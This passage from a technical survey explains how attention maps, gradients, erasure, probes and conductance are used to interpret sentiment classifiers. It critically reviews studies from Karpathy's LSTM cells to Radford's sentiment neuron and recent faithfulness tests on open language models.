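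This makes a sentiment map harder to interpret. Suppose the last position of a language model gives 0.5 to the start marker, 0.15 to "dull", 0.05 to "plot", 0.25 to "superb" and 0.05 to "acting". If the map includes the marker, all four words look pale. If the program hides the marker and rescales the rest, the weights become 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the same as in the one-layer example, and the reader can't see that half of the attention went to the marker. Without a start marker, "dull" would be the first token and might be the darkest word on the map only because of its position.

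Rollout makes the problem worse. In the two-position example, the second position attended only to itself, as the first token must in a left-to-right model. The second position's share of the first position's map rose from 30% after one layer to 51% after two, and would reach 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%, after 12 such layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods favour early tokens in left-to-right models, and recommend adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to.

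### Adding gradients and relevance scores

Rollout and norms give one map per text, whichever label the reader wants explained. Gradients can produce a separate map for each label. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, use a formula from an earlier method called Grad-SAM:

M_k = (1 / LH) Σ_l Σ_m A_lm ∘ ReLU(G_lm,k)

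A_lm is the attention matrix of head m in layer l, and G_lm,k contains the gradients of label k's score with respect to the entries of A_lm. The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and dividing by LH averages over all layers and heads.

In the one-layer classifier, where these gradients are the words' sentiment scores, the formula for the label "positive" gives "superb" 1.5, "acting" 0.1 and the other two words 0. For "negative", it gives "dull" 0.6 and the other words 0. This fixes the problem of sign but hides the evidence against each label.

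With many layers, the products are only an approximation, derived by assuming that the score changes linearly as all the attention weights in a head fall to zero, a state that softmax never allows. Eggen and colleagues then divide the values in M_k using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players. They acknowledge that the result is faithful to M_k and describes the model only as well as M_k does.

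Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, includes the value vector v_i, which is the transformed vector that attention adds up:

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

Here λ_i is the token's weight, c runs over the neurons of the attention output, and w_c is the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to neuron c. If λ_i were the real attention weight, the result would match the word's contribution in the one-layer classifier, except that negative values are missing. But Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with a flatter version to make more words show up, so the map contains weights that the model never used.

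Relevance propagation passes the label's score backwards, layer by layer, through the attention and feed-forward parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts it and rollout as the two standard methods for transformers, and notes that relevance propagation preserves the total at each layer, which attention maps do not. The preserved total is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the same total can be divided among the words in many ways. For example, a logit of 1.0 could be split equally between four words or into −0.6, 0, 1.5 and 0.1.

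*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores with gradients in each attention head to produce a map for each label. It also criticises the evidence for rollout because Abnar and Zuidema compared it only with raw attention and judged both against measures taken from the same network.

### Tests on BERT

*ICE* tested BERT-base on 500 texts from each of two sentiment datasets. It kept the words that a method ranked highest and measured how well they preserved the prediction. Higher scores are better:

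| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention came third on the single sentences of SST-2 and second on the long reviews of IMDB. It beat random words by a statistically significant margin in 33.2% of the IMDB reviews and in none of the SST-2 sentences. No method did well on both datasets, so these results give little support for using any of them as a general tool.

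Mihaila tested 13 existing methods against the words that human annotators had marked in 436 SST-2 sentences. The best method, which combined attention gradients with relevance propagation, reached an F1 score of 0.350, while LIME reached 0.347. Mihaila also trained a network to turn BERT's attention weights into word scores, and it reached 0.398. Its training examples came from two other tasks, with hate speech marked by people and ungrammatical sentences marked by a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mihaila prefers comparison with annotators to deleting words, because deletion produces unnatural text. That objection is fair, but agreement with annotators measures how plausible an explanation is to people, and a network that has learned to mark the words people would mark could do so even where BERT relied on something else.

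### Tests on current language models

Attention explains predictions better in more recent language models than the older studies suggest, at least on long reviews. *ICE* tested seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, it kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. It then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the high-attention tokens did, so 50% is no better than chance.

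| Model | SST-2, deleted | SST-2, replaced | IMDB, deleted | IMDB, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4% | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2% | 52.7% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4% | 59.6% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5% | 56.1% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

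*ICE* calls an explanation faithful if its win rate against random sets of tokens is above 60%. On SST-2, three models passed when the test deleted words, but none passed when it replaced them. On IMDB, four models passed both versions of the test. Text length may explain some of the difference between the datasets. A fifth of a 179-token IMDB review is about 36 tokens, and random sets of that size resemble one another more than the four-token sets from SST-2 do, so an explanation with only a modest advantage can beat nearly all of them.

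GPT-2's low scores on IMDB are weak evidence about attention. In a separate experiment with different prompts, GPT-2 labelled only 42% of IMDB reviews correctly with the standard wording, so it was barely classifying sentiment. On SST-2, its attention win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompt wordings.

Attention also did better than gradients when the test deleted words, with a higher win rate in all seven models on SST-2 and in six of seven on IMDB. In Llama 3.1, the top-ranked word by gradient was sometimes a function word near the start, such as "a" in a sentence that praised a film as "gorgeous, witty, seductive". Serrano and Smith had found that gradients did better than attention in their models with encoders, but they took gradients with respect to the attention weights and used a different removal test.

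Huang and Chan's results point the same way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to label 2,000 texts each from SST-2 and IMDB, then removed tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and tracked how often the label changed. A higher score means that the label changed sooner:

| Dataset and model | Random order | Gradient saliency | Last-layer attention | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
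| SST-2, Llama | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.331 | 0.346 |
| SST-2, Mistral | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| IMDB, Llama | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.257 | 0.262 |
| IMDB, Mistral | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.242 |

Value zeroing erases each token's representation in turn and measures the effect, so it is a kind of intervention. Attention did about as well and took 0.31 seconds per IMDB review on Llama, compared with 45 seconds for value zeroing. This is a good reason to use the attention map for a quick list of words worth deleting. Gradient saliency was no better than a random order.

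Huang and Chan don't rely on this test alone, because text with many missing words is unlike anything the model normally reads. Their main measure blanks out each word's vector at random, with a probability that depends on the word's importance score. An earlier version of the measure favored methods with higher average scores, because they kept more words. On IMDB, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17, and the random scores performed better. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

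With that correction, attention beat random scores on SST-2 in both models when the test kept the important words. When the test removed them, random scores did better, by 0.312 to 0.296 in one model and 0.466 to 0.336 in the other. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the best removal score of any method on both sentiment datasets, 0.334 on SST-2 and 0.211 on IMDB, compared with 0.308 and 0.182 for random scores. The assessment of an attention map can therefore depend on the model, the length of the text and how the test removes words.

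These tests use open models, because attention maps require access to a model's internal values. They measure whether the attended words affect the answer, not whether attention gives those words their effect. Huang and Chan come closest to separating the two in a further test, where they blank out words but keep the attention weights computed for the original text. In that test, several methods did better than attention on average across all tasks, and Huang and Chan conclude that some attended words have little effect on the output. On IMDB, though, attention still had the highest scores for one of the two models.

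## How are influential neurons found?

The other popular explanation scores neurons instead of words, in the hope that a few of them account for a prediction or hold a property such as sentiment or negation. Unlike attention weights, these scores are not ready-made numbers inside the network, so researchers have to derive them. Five procedures are common, and they measure different things:

| Procedure | What it needs | What it gives | What it can show |
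|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | any text | a neuron's value at each position | the neuron's activity goes with some feature of these texts |
| Gradient saliency | a text and a label | a score for each neuron | how fast the output responds to a tiny change in the neuron |
| Erasure | texts with correct labels | a score for each neuron | setting the neuron to zero changes the output |
| Probe weights | texts labelled for a property | a ranking of neurons | the property can be read from the neurons, and which ones the probe relied on |
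| Conductance | a text and a blank baseline | a signed score for each neuron | how much of the output's change from the baseline passes through the neuron |

### Reading activations over text

The simplest procedure is to run the network over some text, colour each character or word by one neuron's value, and look for a pattern. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this with LSTMs trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. An LSTM keeps its running memory in a vector c, whose coordinates are called cells, and they coloured the text by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell began each line with a high value that fell steadily until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments. The quotation cell kept track of quotes about 230 characters long, although errors were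 propagated back over only 100 characters during training.

Such pictures show what a cell's value correlates with in the text someone looked at, but not how often the pattern fails elsewhere or whether the network uses it. The next layer receives tanh(c) multiplied by an output gate, a number between 0 and 1, so a brightly coloured cell may contribute almost nothing at that position.

Karpathy estimated in a blog post that about 5% of the cells had learned something interpretable, and called many of his interpretations "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads its information over a large state. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi add that the method is subjective, too slow for a whole network, and poor at finding neurons that work only as a group.

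Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the same idea to sentiment. They trained a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a BiLSTM on SST, with 60 coordinates per vector, and plotted all 60 values for selected words and phrases. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few coordinates, and adding a negation reversed the sign of some others. The pattern was less clear for negation, but they still describe the coordinates that mark it as "surprisingly localist", meaning that a few neurons seem to mark it.

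The evidence for this is a small set of phrases that they chose, and they did not test the effect of altering the coordinates. A simpler explanation is that a coordinate that changes sign between "good" and "not good" is a sentiment neuron rather than a negation neuron, since negation usually reverses the sentiment of a phrase. Telling the two apart would require other phrases. For instance, a negation neuron should respond in the same way to "not good" and "not bad", despite their different sentiments.

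Li and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found "not good" among the negative words and "not bad" closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. They conclude that the network has learned an asymmetry that linguists have described in English, rather than one fixed operation for "not". But the plot would look much the same if the network simply counted "not" as a negative word.

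### Gradient saliency

Jain and Wallace used gradients to score whole words, but the method can also score single coordinates. Li and colleagues take the score S that the network gives to a label and treat it as roughly linear in the input vector e:

S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e

The saliency of a coordinate is the absolute value of its entry in w. Li and colleagues computed it for every coordinate of every word vector, so "I hate the movie." gives a grid of 5 × 60 scores. The same calculation works for neurons in a hidden layer.

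In that sentence, all three networks had their highest saliency at "hate", and in the BiLSTM the other words had almost none. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the standard recurrent network had nearly all its saliency on the second clause, yet it correctly labelled the sentence very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the second clause alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so the first clause must have determined the full sentence's label despite its low saliency. They present this as a limitation of their method.

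A neuron's gradient measures only the effect of small changes around its current value. Suppose a neuron y measures praise and has a value of 2 on some review. A later neuron computes z = min(y, 1), so praise beyond 1 has no effect, and the logit is 3z − 1. For this review, z is 1, the logit is 2 and the probability of "positive" is 0.88. A slightly higher or lower y leaves z at 1, so the gradient is zero and y comes last in the saliency ranking. But without any praise, y would be 0, the logit would be −1 and the probability would be 0.27, so the label depends on y even though its gradient is zero.

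Saliency can also overrate a neuron, because one with a steep gradient may have a value near zero on this review and so contribute very little to its label. Saliency is an absolute value, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison, so it has no sign.

### Erasure

Erasure would catch the neuron y, because it replaces the tiny change with a large one. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set one coordinate d to zero, run the rest of the trained network and compare the probability of the correct label before and after. With S(e) = −ln P(correct label) for an example e, the importance of d is the average relative change:

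I(d) = (1 / |E|) Σ_e [S(e, without d) − S(e)] / S(e)

E is the set of examples. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would give important neurons negative scores, but its tables use positive scores for them. Setting y to zero lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27, so S rises from 0.13 to 1.31 and the importance is about 9.3.

Because the score is relative, it depends heavily on how confident the network was initially. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.65 scores about 42, while a drop of the same size from 0.60 to 0.26 scores 1.6. An average over many examples may therefore mainly reflect the few on which the network was nearly certain.

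Li and colleagues tested the 50 coordinates of ready-made word vectors on eight tasks, including labeling single words by sentiment. In the GloVe vectors, coordinate 31 was by far the most important for almost all the tasks. When they removed it and retrained the classifiers, coordinate 26 became the most important. When they removed both and retrained again, importance spread over most of the other coordinates and performance did not fall.

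Both coordinates were related to how common a word is, which is useful for many tasks rather than specific to one. A high erasure score is therefore not evidence that a neuron represents the property the classifier predicts. The experiment also showed that the trained classifier depended on coordinate 31 even though the task didn't require it.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them, also spread importance more evenly. For part-of-speech labelling, importance was more evenly spread in higher layers than in the word vectors, and scores in those layers were generally lower. Neurons closer to the output may therefore be less likely to stand out individually.

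Li and colleagues erased words instead of neurons when they tested whole sentences from SST. "Wonderful" had an average importance of 9.5 in a BiLSTM, 3.3 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a standard recurrent network. They conclude that the BiLSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words. It was also the most accurate of the three, so its scores may be higher because it was more confident in the correct labels.

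The most useful result was a list of words with negative scores, whose removal made the correct label more likely. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive sentence, the BiLSTM did better without "bonehead". In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", it did better without "revelatory". Attention weights can't produce such a list because they are never negative. Li and colleagues recommend the list for analysing errors.

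Li and colleagues also trained a second network to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. On hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location, this network had to delete more words for a BiLSTM than for a classifier with attention, and some of those words concerned the wrong aspect of the hotel. They see this as a sign that the attention classifier is better. The BiLSTM labelled only 29.8% of the room ratings correctly, so some of the odd deletions may explain its mistakes.

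The weakness of erasure, as Mueller noted, is that it sets neurons to zero. Zero is a natural value for the neuron y, where it means "no praise", but a neuron that always lies between 4 and 6 never takes it. A large effect from zeroing such a neuron may only show that the layers above don't work properly with an unfamiliar value. Zeroing GloVe's coordinate 31 gives every word, common or rare, the same value there, and the classifier may never have received that value together with the word's other 49 coordinates. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other neurons may compensate for the missing one. Testing groups of neurons would help, but, as Sajjad and colleagues note, there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

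### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

A linear probe has one weight per neuron for each label, so neurons can be ranked by the size of their weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed a supervised method of this kind for finding neurons linked to linguistic properties. To find negation neurons, for example, a researcher would collect activations at words inside and outside the scope of a negation, train the probe to separate them, and list the neurons with the largest weights.

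The ranking depends on how the researcher trains the probe. The training objective usually contains a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation:

−Σ ln P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ_n |θ_n| + λ₂ Σ_n θ_n²

Here θ_n is the weight on neuron n. A probe with only the first penalty (L1) tends to give most neurons a weight of zero, while one with only the second (L2) spreads its weight over neurons that carry the same information. Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their well-known work on a single "sentiment neuron". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined both penalties, a method called an elastic net, because neurons often work in groups.

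The choice of penalty can change how neurons rank. Suppose neurons A and B nearly always have the same value, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair and 1.5 on neuron C. The pair's L2 penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 if A gets all the weight and 1² + 1² = 2 if A and B share it equally. The probe therefore splits the weight, and C ranks first. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so if A is even slightly more informative than B, the probe tends to put all the weight on A. A then ranks first and B last, although the network's activations haven't changed. Unless the researcher first rescales all the neurons, the ranking also depends on their scale, because a neuron with values ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the probe.

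Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured how much such rankings differ. They ranked the 768 neurons in each layer of BERT for parts of speech and compared the top 10 to 50 neurons from different methods. One method needs no probe and ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activation on words with the property and their mean activation on other words.

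| Rankings compared | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|
| Elastic net and difference in means | up to 66% |
| Elastic net and L1 | up to 64% |
| L2 and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random choice and any method | under 3% |

The L1 and L2 probes use the same activations and labels and differ only in the penalty, yet most of their top neurons are different. A statement such as "these ten neurons encode negation" is therefore incomplete without the penalty used to produce the list.

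Fan and colleagues suggest trusting the neurons that several methods agree on. They concede that agreement among similar methods could count against a better method that finds different neurons. None of the methods they compare changes a neuron and reruns the network, which is a more serious problem for anyone explaining predictions. Even perfect agreement would show only where the property is easiest to read.

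High probe accuracy doesn't validate a neuron ranking. A fresh probe using only the top 100 neurons from the L2 ranking identified parts of speech with 98% accuracy, but a probe using 100 randomly chosen neurons still reached 92%.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, designed a measure that deals with cases like the neuron y, where the gradient is zero because the neuron has already had its full effect. They start from integrated gradients, the method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Here the path is a straight line from a baseline x′, in which every word vector is zero, to the text's word vectors x. If F is the output, the score of input coordinate i is

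IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The scores of all the input coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output.

Conductance is the part of this total that passes through one neuron y. By the chain rule, an input affects the output through y at a rate of ∂F/∂y multiplied by ∂y/∂x_i, which gives

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα.

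The method multiplies each small change in y along the line by the output's sensitivity to y at that point, then adds up the results. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′). Leaving out the sum over i gives the conductance for a single input coordinate, which shows how much of a particular word's effect goes through y.

For the review with excess praise, suppose y rises evenly from 0 to 2 along the line. Taking the logit as the output, the measures compare as follows:

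| Measure | Score for y |
|---|---|
| Activation | 2 |
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the line) | 1.5 |
| Conductance | 3 |
| Drop in the logit when y is set to zero | 3 |

Over the first half of the line, the logit rises by 3 for each unit of y, then stays flat. Conductance therefore assigns y the full rise from −1 to 2. Internal influence leaves out how far y moved, which can reverse the sign. A neuron that falls while the gradient is positive lowers the output but still gets a positive score.

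Conductance also involves arbitrary choices. The result depends on the baseline, and most points on the line between the baseline and the review are inputs that no review produces, such as "every word at 40% strength". The scores can also add up to the correct total without being divided correctly among the neurons, for the same reason as with relevance propagation in transformers.

### A review classifier with 256 filters

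Dhamdhere and colleagues tried conductance on a convolutional sentiment classifier trained on reviews. The network has 64 filters for each window length from three to six words. Each filter moves along the text, computes a weighted sum over each window and keeps only its strongest response, so a review becomes a vector of 256 numbers. These pass through a layer of ten neurons to the output.

For 100 SST inputs, they removed filters one at a time and correlated the change in the output with each importance measure:

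| Measure | Average correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Activation | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |

Activation did badly because a strongly active filter can push the output in either direction. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the 0.99 partly an artefact, because removing one filter is much like taking a single step along the gradient. That is a fair objection if the aim is to find the best general measure of importance, but the simpler measure is better for predicting the effect of removing a filter from this network.

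They then computed the sign of each filter's conductance on about 4,000 SST sentences. Nearly every filter pushed in the same direction, positive or negative, in all the sentences where it had an effect. They call this a division of labour. Some of it probably follows from the network's design. If a filter's output is never negative and the layers above are close to linear, as the 0.99 suggests, the filter's influence will nearly always have the same sign as its connection to the output. The finding still shows which way each filter pushes, but not what it detects.

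In the sentiment classifier, the influence on each input's prediction was spread over a relatively large number of filters, with positive and negative effects that partly cancelled out. A short list of the most influential neurons would therefore leave out much of what produced the prediction. In an image classifier they also studied, by contrast, 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters were enough to account for a label, and removing an average of 3.7 changed it.

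To find out whether the network handles negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran "this is not good" and found three filters with high conductance for which the words "not good" accounted for much of the effect. One sentence can't show what a filter does in general, so they searched the 4,000 SST sentences for others on which any of the three had high conductance. Some contained a negation, such as "The results, if not memorable, are at least interesting." Others only weakened a claim, as in "mildly amusing", and some did neither. The researchers say that these filters capture negation, "diminishing" and some stray errors.

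The same search starting from "not bad" found sentences that mostly contained a negation, such as one that calls a film "never boring". They conclude that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it. This goes further than their evidence, especially for the three "not good" filters. They show about ten sentences for each search and don't say what share of the high-scoring sentences contained a negation, or how many negated sentences the filters missed. They also don't report removing the three filters together to see whether "this is not good" is then classified as positive. A filter that covers at most six words also can't connect "n't" with "humor" in the sentence about cleverness, wit and intelligent humor, so the network must handle longer negations in some other way or not at all.

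### Are the most readable neurons the ones the network uses?

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether the neurons that best reveal a property also affect the output. They studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender rather than sentiment, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per layer. They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second uses a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve and adds the most informative neuron at each step. The third uses the difference in means and needs no probe.

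They first gave each probe only the top neurons from a ranking and measured how well it could predict the property. For small sets of neurons, the Gaussian ranking was the best, even when the linear probe used it. For large sets, the linear ranking was better, and the difference in means was usually worse than both. They also found cases in which one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The higher accuracy in those cases was due to the quality of the probe, not of the list of neurons.

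They then changed the top neurons in each ranking and checked the words that the model predicted. In most cases, they could set about 400 neurons to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without producing more errors. After they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation, which suggests that it had broken down rather than lost one property.

Their other intervention shifts each selected neuron from the average for one value of the property towards the average for another:

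h_n → h_n + a_n (mean_new − mean_old)

The factor a_n is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. If the neurons control tense, changing them should turn "makes" into "made" rather than an unrelated word. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the difference-in-means ranking changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions kept the right word but had the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the predictions and never produced the right word with the wrong gender.

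The table shows the percentage of predictions in layer 2 that changed in the intended way, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets, at the point where shifting more brought little further gain:

| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

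The Gaussian ranking was the best for reading a property from a few neurons but the worst for changing it. Ranking by the difference in means was usually the worst for reading, but it needed the fewest neurons, or tied for the fewest, to change the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

However, the comparison favours the difference in means. That ranking selects the neurons with the largest gap between the two averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to this gap, so the same number of neurons produces a bigger total shift than under the other rankings. This may explain some of its larger effect. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total shift. The shifts were also large, with the top neuron moving by eight times the gap between the averages. Like zeroing, such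 a shift can push a neuron to values it never normally takes, so it may show how the neuron could affect the output rather than how it does on ordinary text.

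## Does a single neuron carry sentiment?

The best-known neuron in sentiment research comes from a network trained without any sentiment labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on over 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, to predict each next byte (one character in ordinary English text). The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this kind of LSTM, the current byte changes how the old hidden state feeds into the new one. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

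Keeping track of sentiment helps a network predict the next few bytes of text. After the complaint "It broke within a week and I am very", for example, "disappointed" is more likely than "pleased". Radford and colleagues think this may be why their network learned to represent sentiment, but they say it is an open question why it did so in such a tidy form.

To classify a review, they ran it through the network and kept the final value of each unit (between −1 and 1). They then trained a logistic regression on these 4,096 numbers, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and left the network unchanged. On two-way SST, this classifier reached 91.8%, ahead of the previous best of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result.

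An L1 penalty helps most when only a few of many features matter, so its success with so few examples suggested that sentiment depended on only a few units. Radford and colleagues looked at how much each unit contributed, and one stood out. Its final values on IMDB reviews have a distribution with two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A classifier that only checks whether this unit is above a threshold got 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews right. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%, a difference of 145 reviews out of 25,000.

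The near tie shows that the other 4,095 units add little to what this unit already provides on IMDB. Radford and colleagues took the near tie as a sign that a single number holds "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis", but that doesn't follow, because the other units would also add little if they held the same information.

### Setting the unit by hand

A network that predicts the next byte can write reviews by picking a byte, feeding it back in and repeating. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step, and printed five random samples for each setting. At +1 the network produced texts such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints such as "A waste of time and money."

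Three of the five negative samples also contain praise, including "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The praise could also come from other units that influence sentiment, since the network went on computing those as usual.

Holding the unit at ±1 provides causal evidence, unlike the threshold classifier's score, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper doesn't report how often readers would judge the generated text negative across a large sample, or what happens when another unit is held at ±1. On normal text, the unit's value changes over the course of a passage, and Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, so holding it at an extreme throughout may overstate its usual influence.

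The method was good enough for others to adopt. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes replacing the unit's output with +1 or −1 to make a generator write fake reviews with the sentiment an attacker wants.

### Taking the unit away

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, put the unit through the opposite test. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released and trained logistic regressions on its final values, with all the units, without the sentiment unit, and with only that unit. MR consists of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and CR of customer reviews. The table shows accuracy on test texts:

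| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 points. On SST it rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest say that the unit appears to hinder the classifier there. They tested on a fifth of the dataset, so the rise amounts to only two or three more sentences classified correctly, which is no evidence that the unit hinders the classifier.

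The last row also weakens the claim that a single unit holds nearly all the sentiment information. On the three collections of short texts, the full set of units beat the sentiment unit by about 3 points, which on SST removes over a quarter of the errors.

They next drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on SST. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. This can happen even if most units are poor guides to sentiment, because a classifier combines many of them. If 100 units each predicted the right label 57% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. Units in a real network share many of their errors, so the gain from adding more is smaller, but a trained classifier can also give the better units more weight.

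This comparison is a good argument against sentiment being found in only one place, but a weaker one against the unit itself, because the random sets use 100 numbers and the unit only one. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, largest first, the remaining ones still matched the sentiment unit until only about 100 were left. The unit is therefore an unusually compact summary of sentiment, although they also found some other single units that came close to it.

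They also tried deleting each unit in turn. The best of these deletions raised accuracy on SST to 92.15%, although the deleted unit was barely better than chance when used alone. They conclude that some units interfere with classification. But the highest of thousands of nearly equal scores will be above the average by luck, and deleting several such units together did not substantially improve accuracy.

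### How the review ends

A classifier that uses only the final values depends on what the network has kept from the earlier text. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text and scoring the results against the original labels. They compared the final values with each unit's average over the whole text:

| Test texts | Final values: unchanged | "Wonderful" | "Terrible" | Average values: unchanged | "Wonderful" | "Terrible" |
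|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.8% | 52.2% | 72.2% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| CR | 91.4% | 77.1% | 48.0% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| IMDB, one word added | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| IMDB, ten words added | 92.3% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 92.7% |

Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so an accuracy of 50.3% after adding ten positive words suggests that the classifier labelled almost every review "positive". Some of these labels aren't really mistakes, since ten words of praise make a review more favourable and its original label may no longer fit. This explanation is less convincing for the drop on SST, where only one word was added.

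The averages were much more robust, partly because "wonderful" has nine letters and an SST sentence has about a hundred characters, so the new word accounts for only about a tenth of the average. However, averaging lowers accuracy on unchanged short texts.

These tests used all the units, so they don't show how the sentiment unit behaves by itself. It is probably affected too, because a running estimate of local sentiment will follow the last thing a reviewer writes. Radford and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness. On Yelp, accuracy rose by little more than 1 point as they increased the number of labelled reviews ten-thousandfold, and they suggest that one reason is the network's focus on the last few sentences of a document. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the unit holds the sentiment of the recent text than that of the whole review.

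### Sufficient but not necessary

The two papers seem to disagree about whether the unit matters, but their results are compatible. Suppose a network has a unit u that equals 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, and another unit r that always equals 0.2u. With an L1 penalty, the classifier gives u a weight of 3 and ignores r, which would need a weight of 15. There are then two ways to take u away:

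| What the researcher does | Weight on u | Weight on r | Logit for a positive review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Sets u to zero in the trained classifier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Deletes u and trains a new classifier | none | 15 | 3 | 0.95 |

In the second row the classifier is useless, because it depended entirely on u. In the third it works as well as before, because r contains the same information. (The penalty would make the new weight somewhat smaller than 15, but the labels would be the same.)

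Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, as in the third row. They showed that sentiment can be read from the network without the unit, but they did not test whether the original classifier relied on it. The original classifier probably did, given how much weight it put on the unit. Setting the unit to zero in that classifier, without retraining, would have been a direct check.

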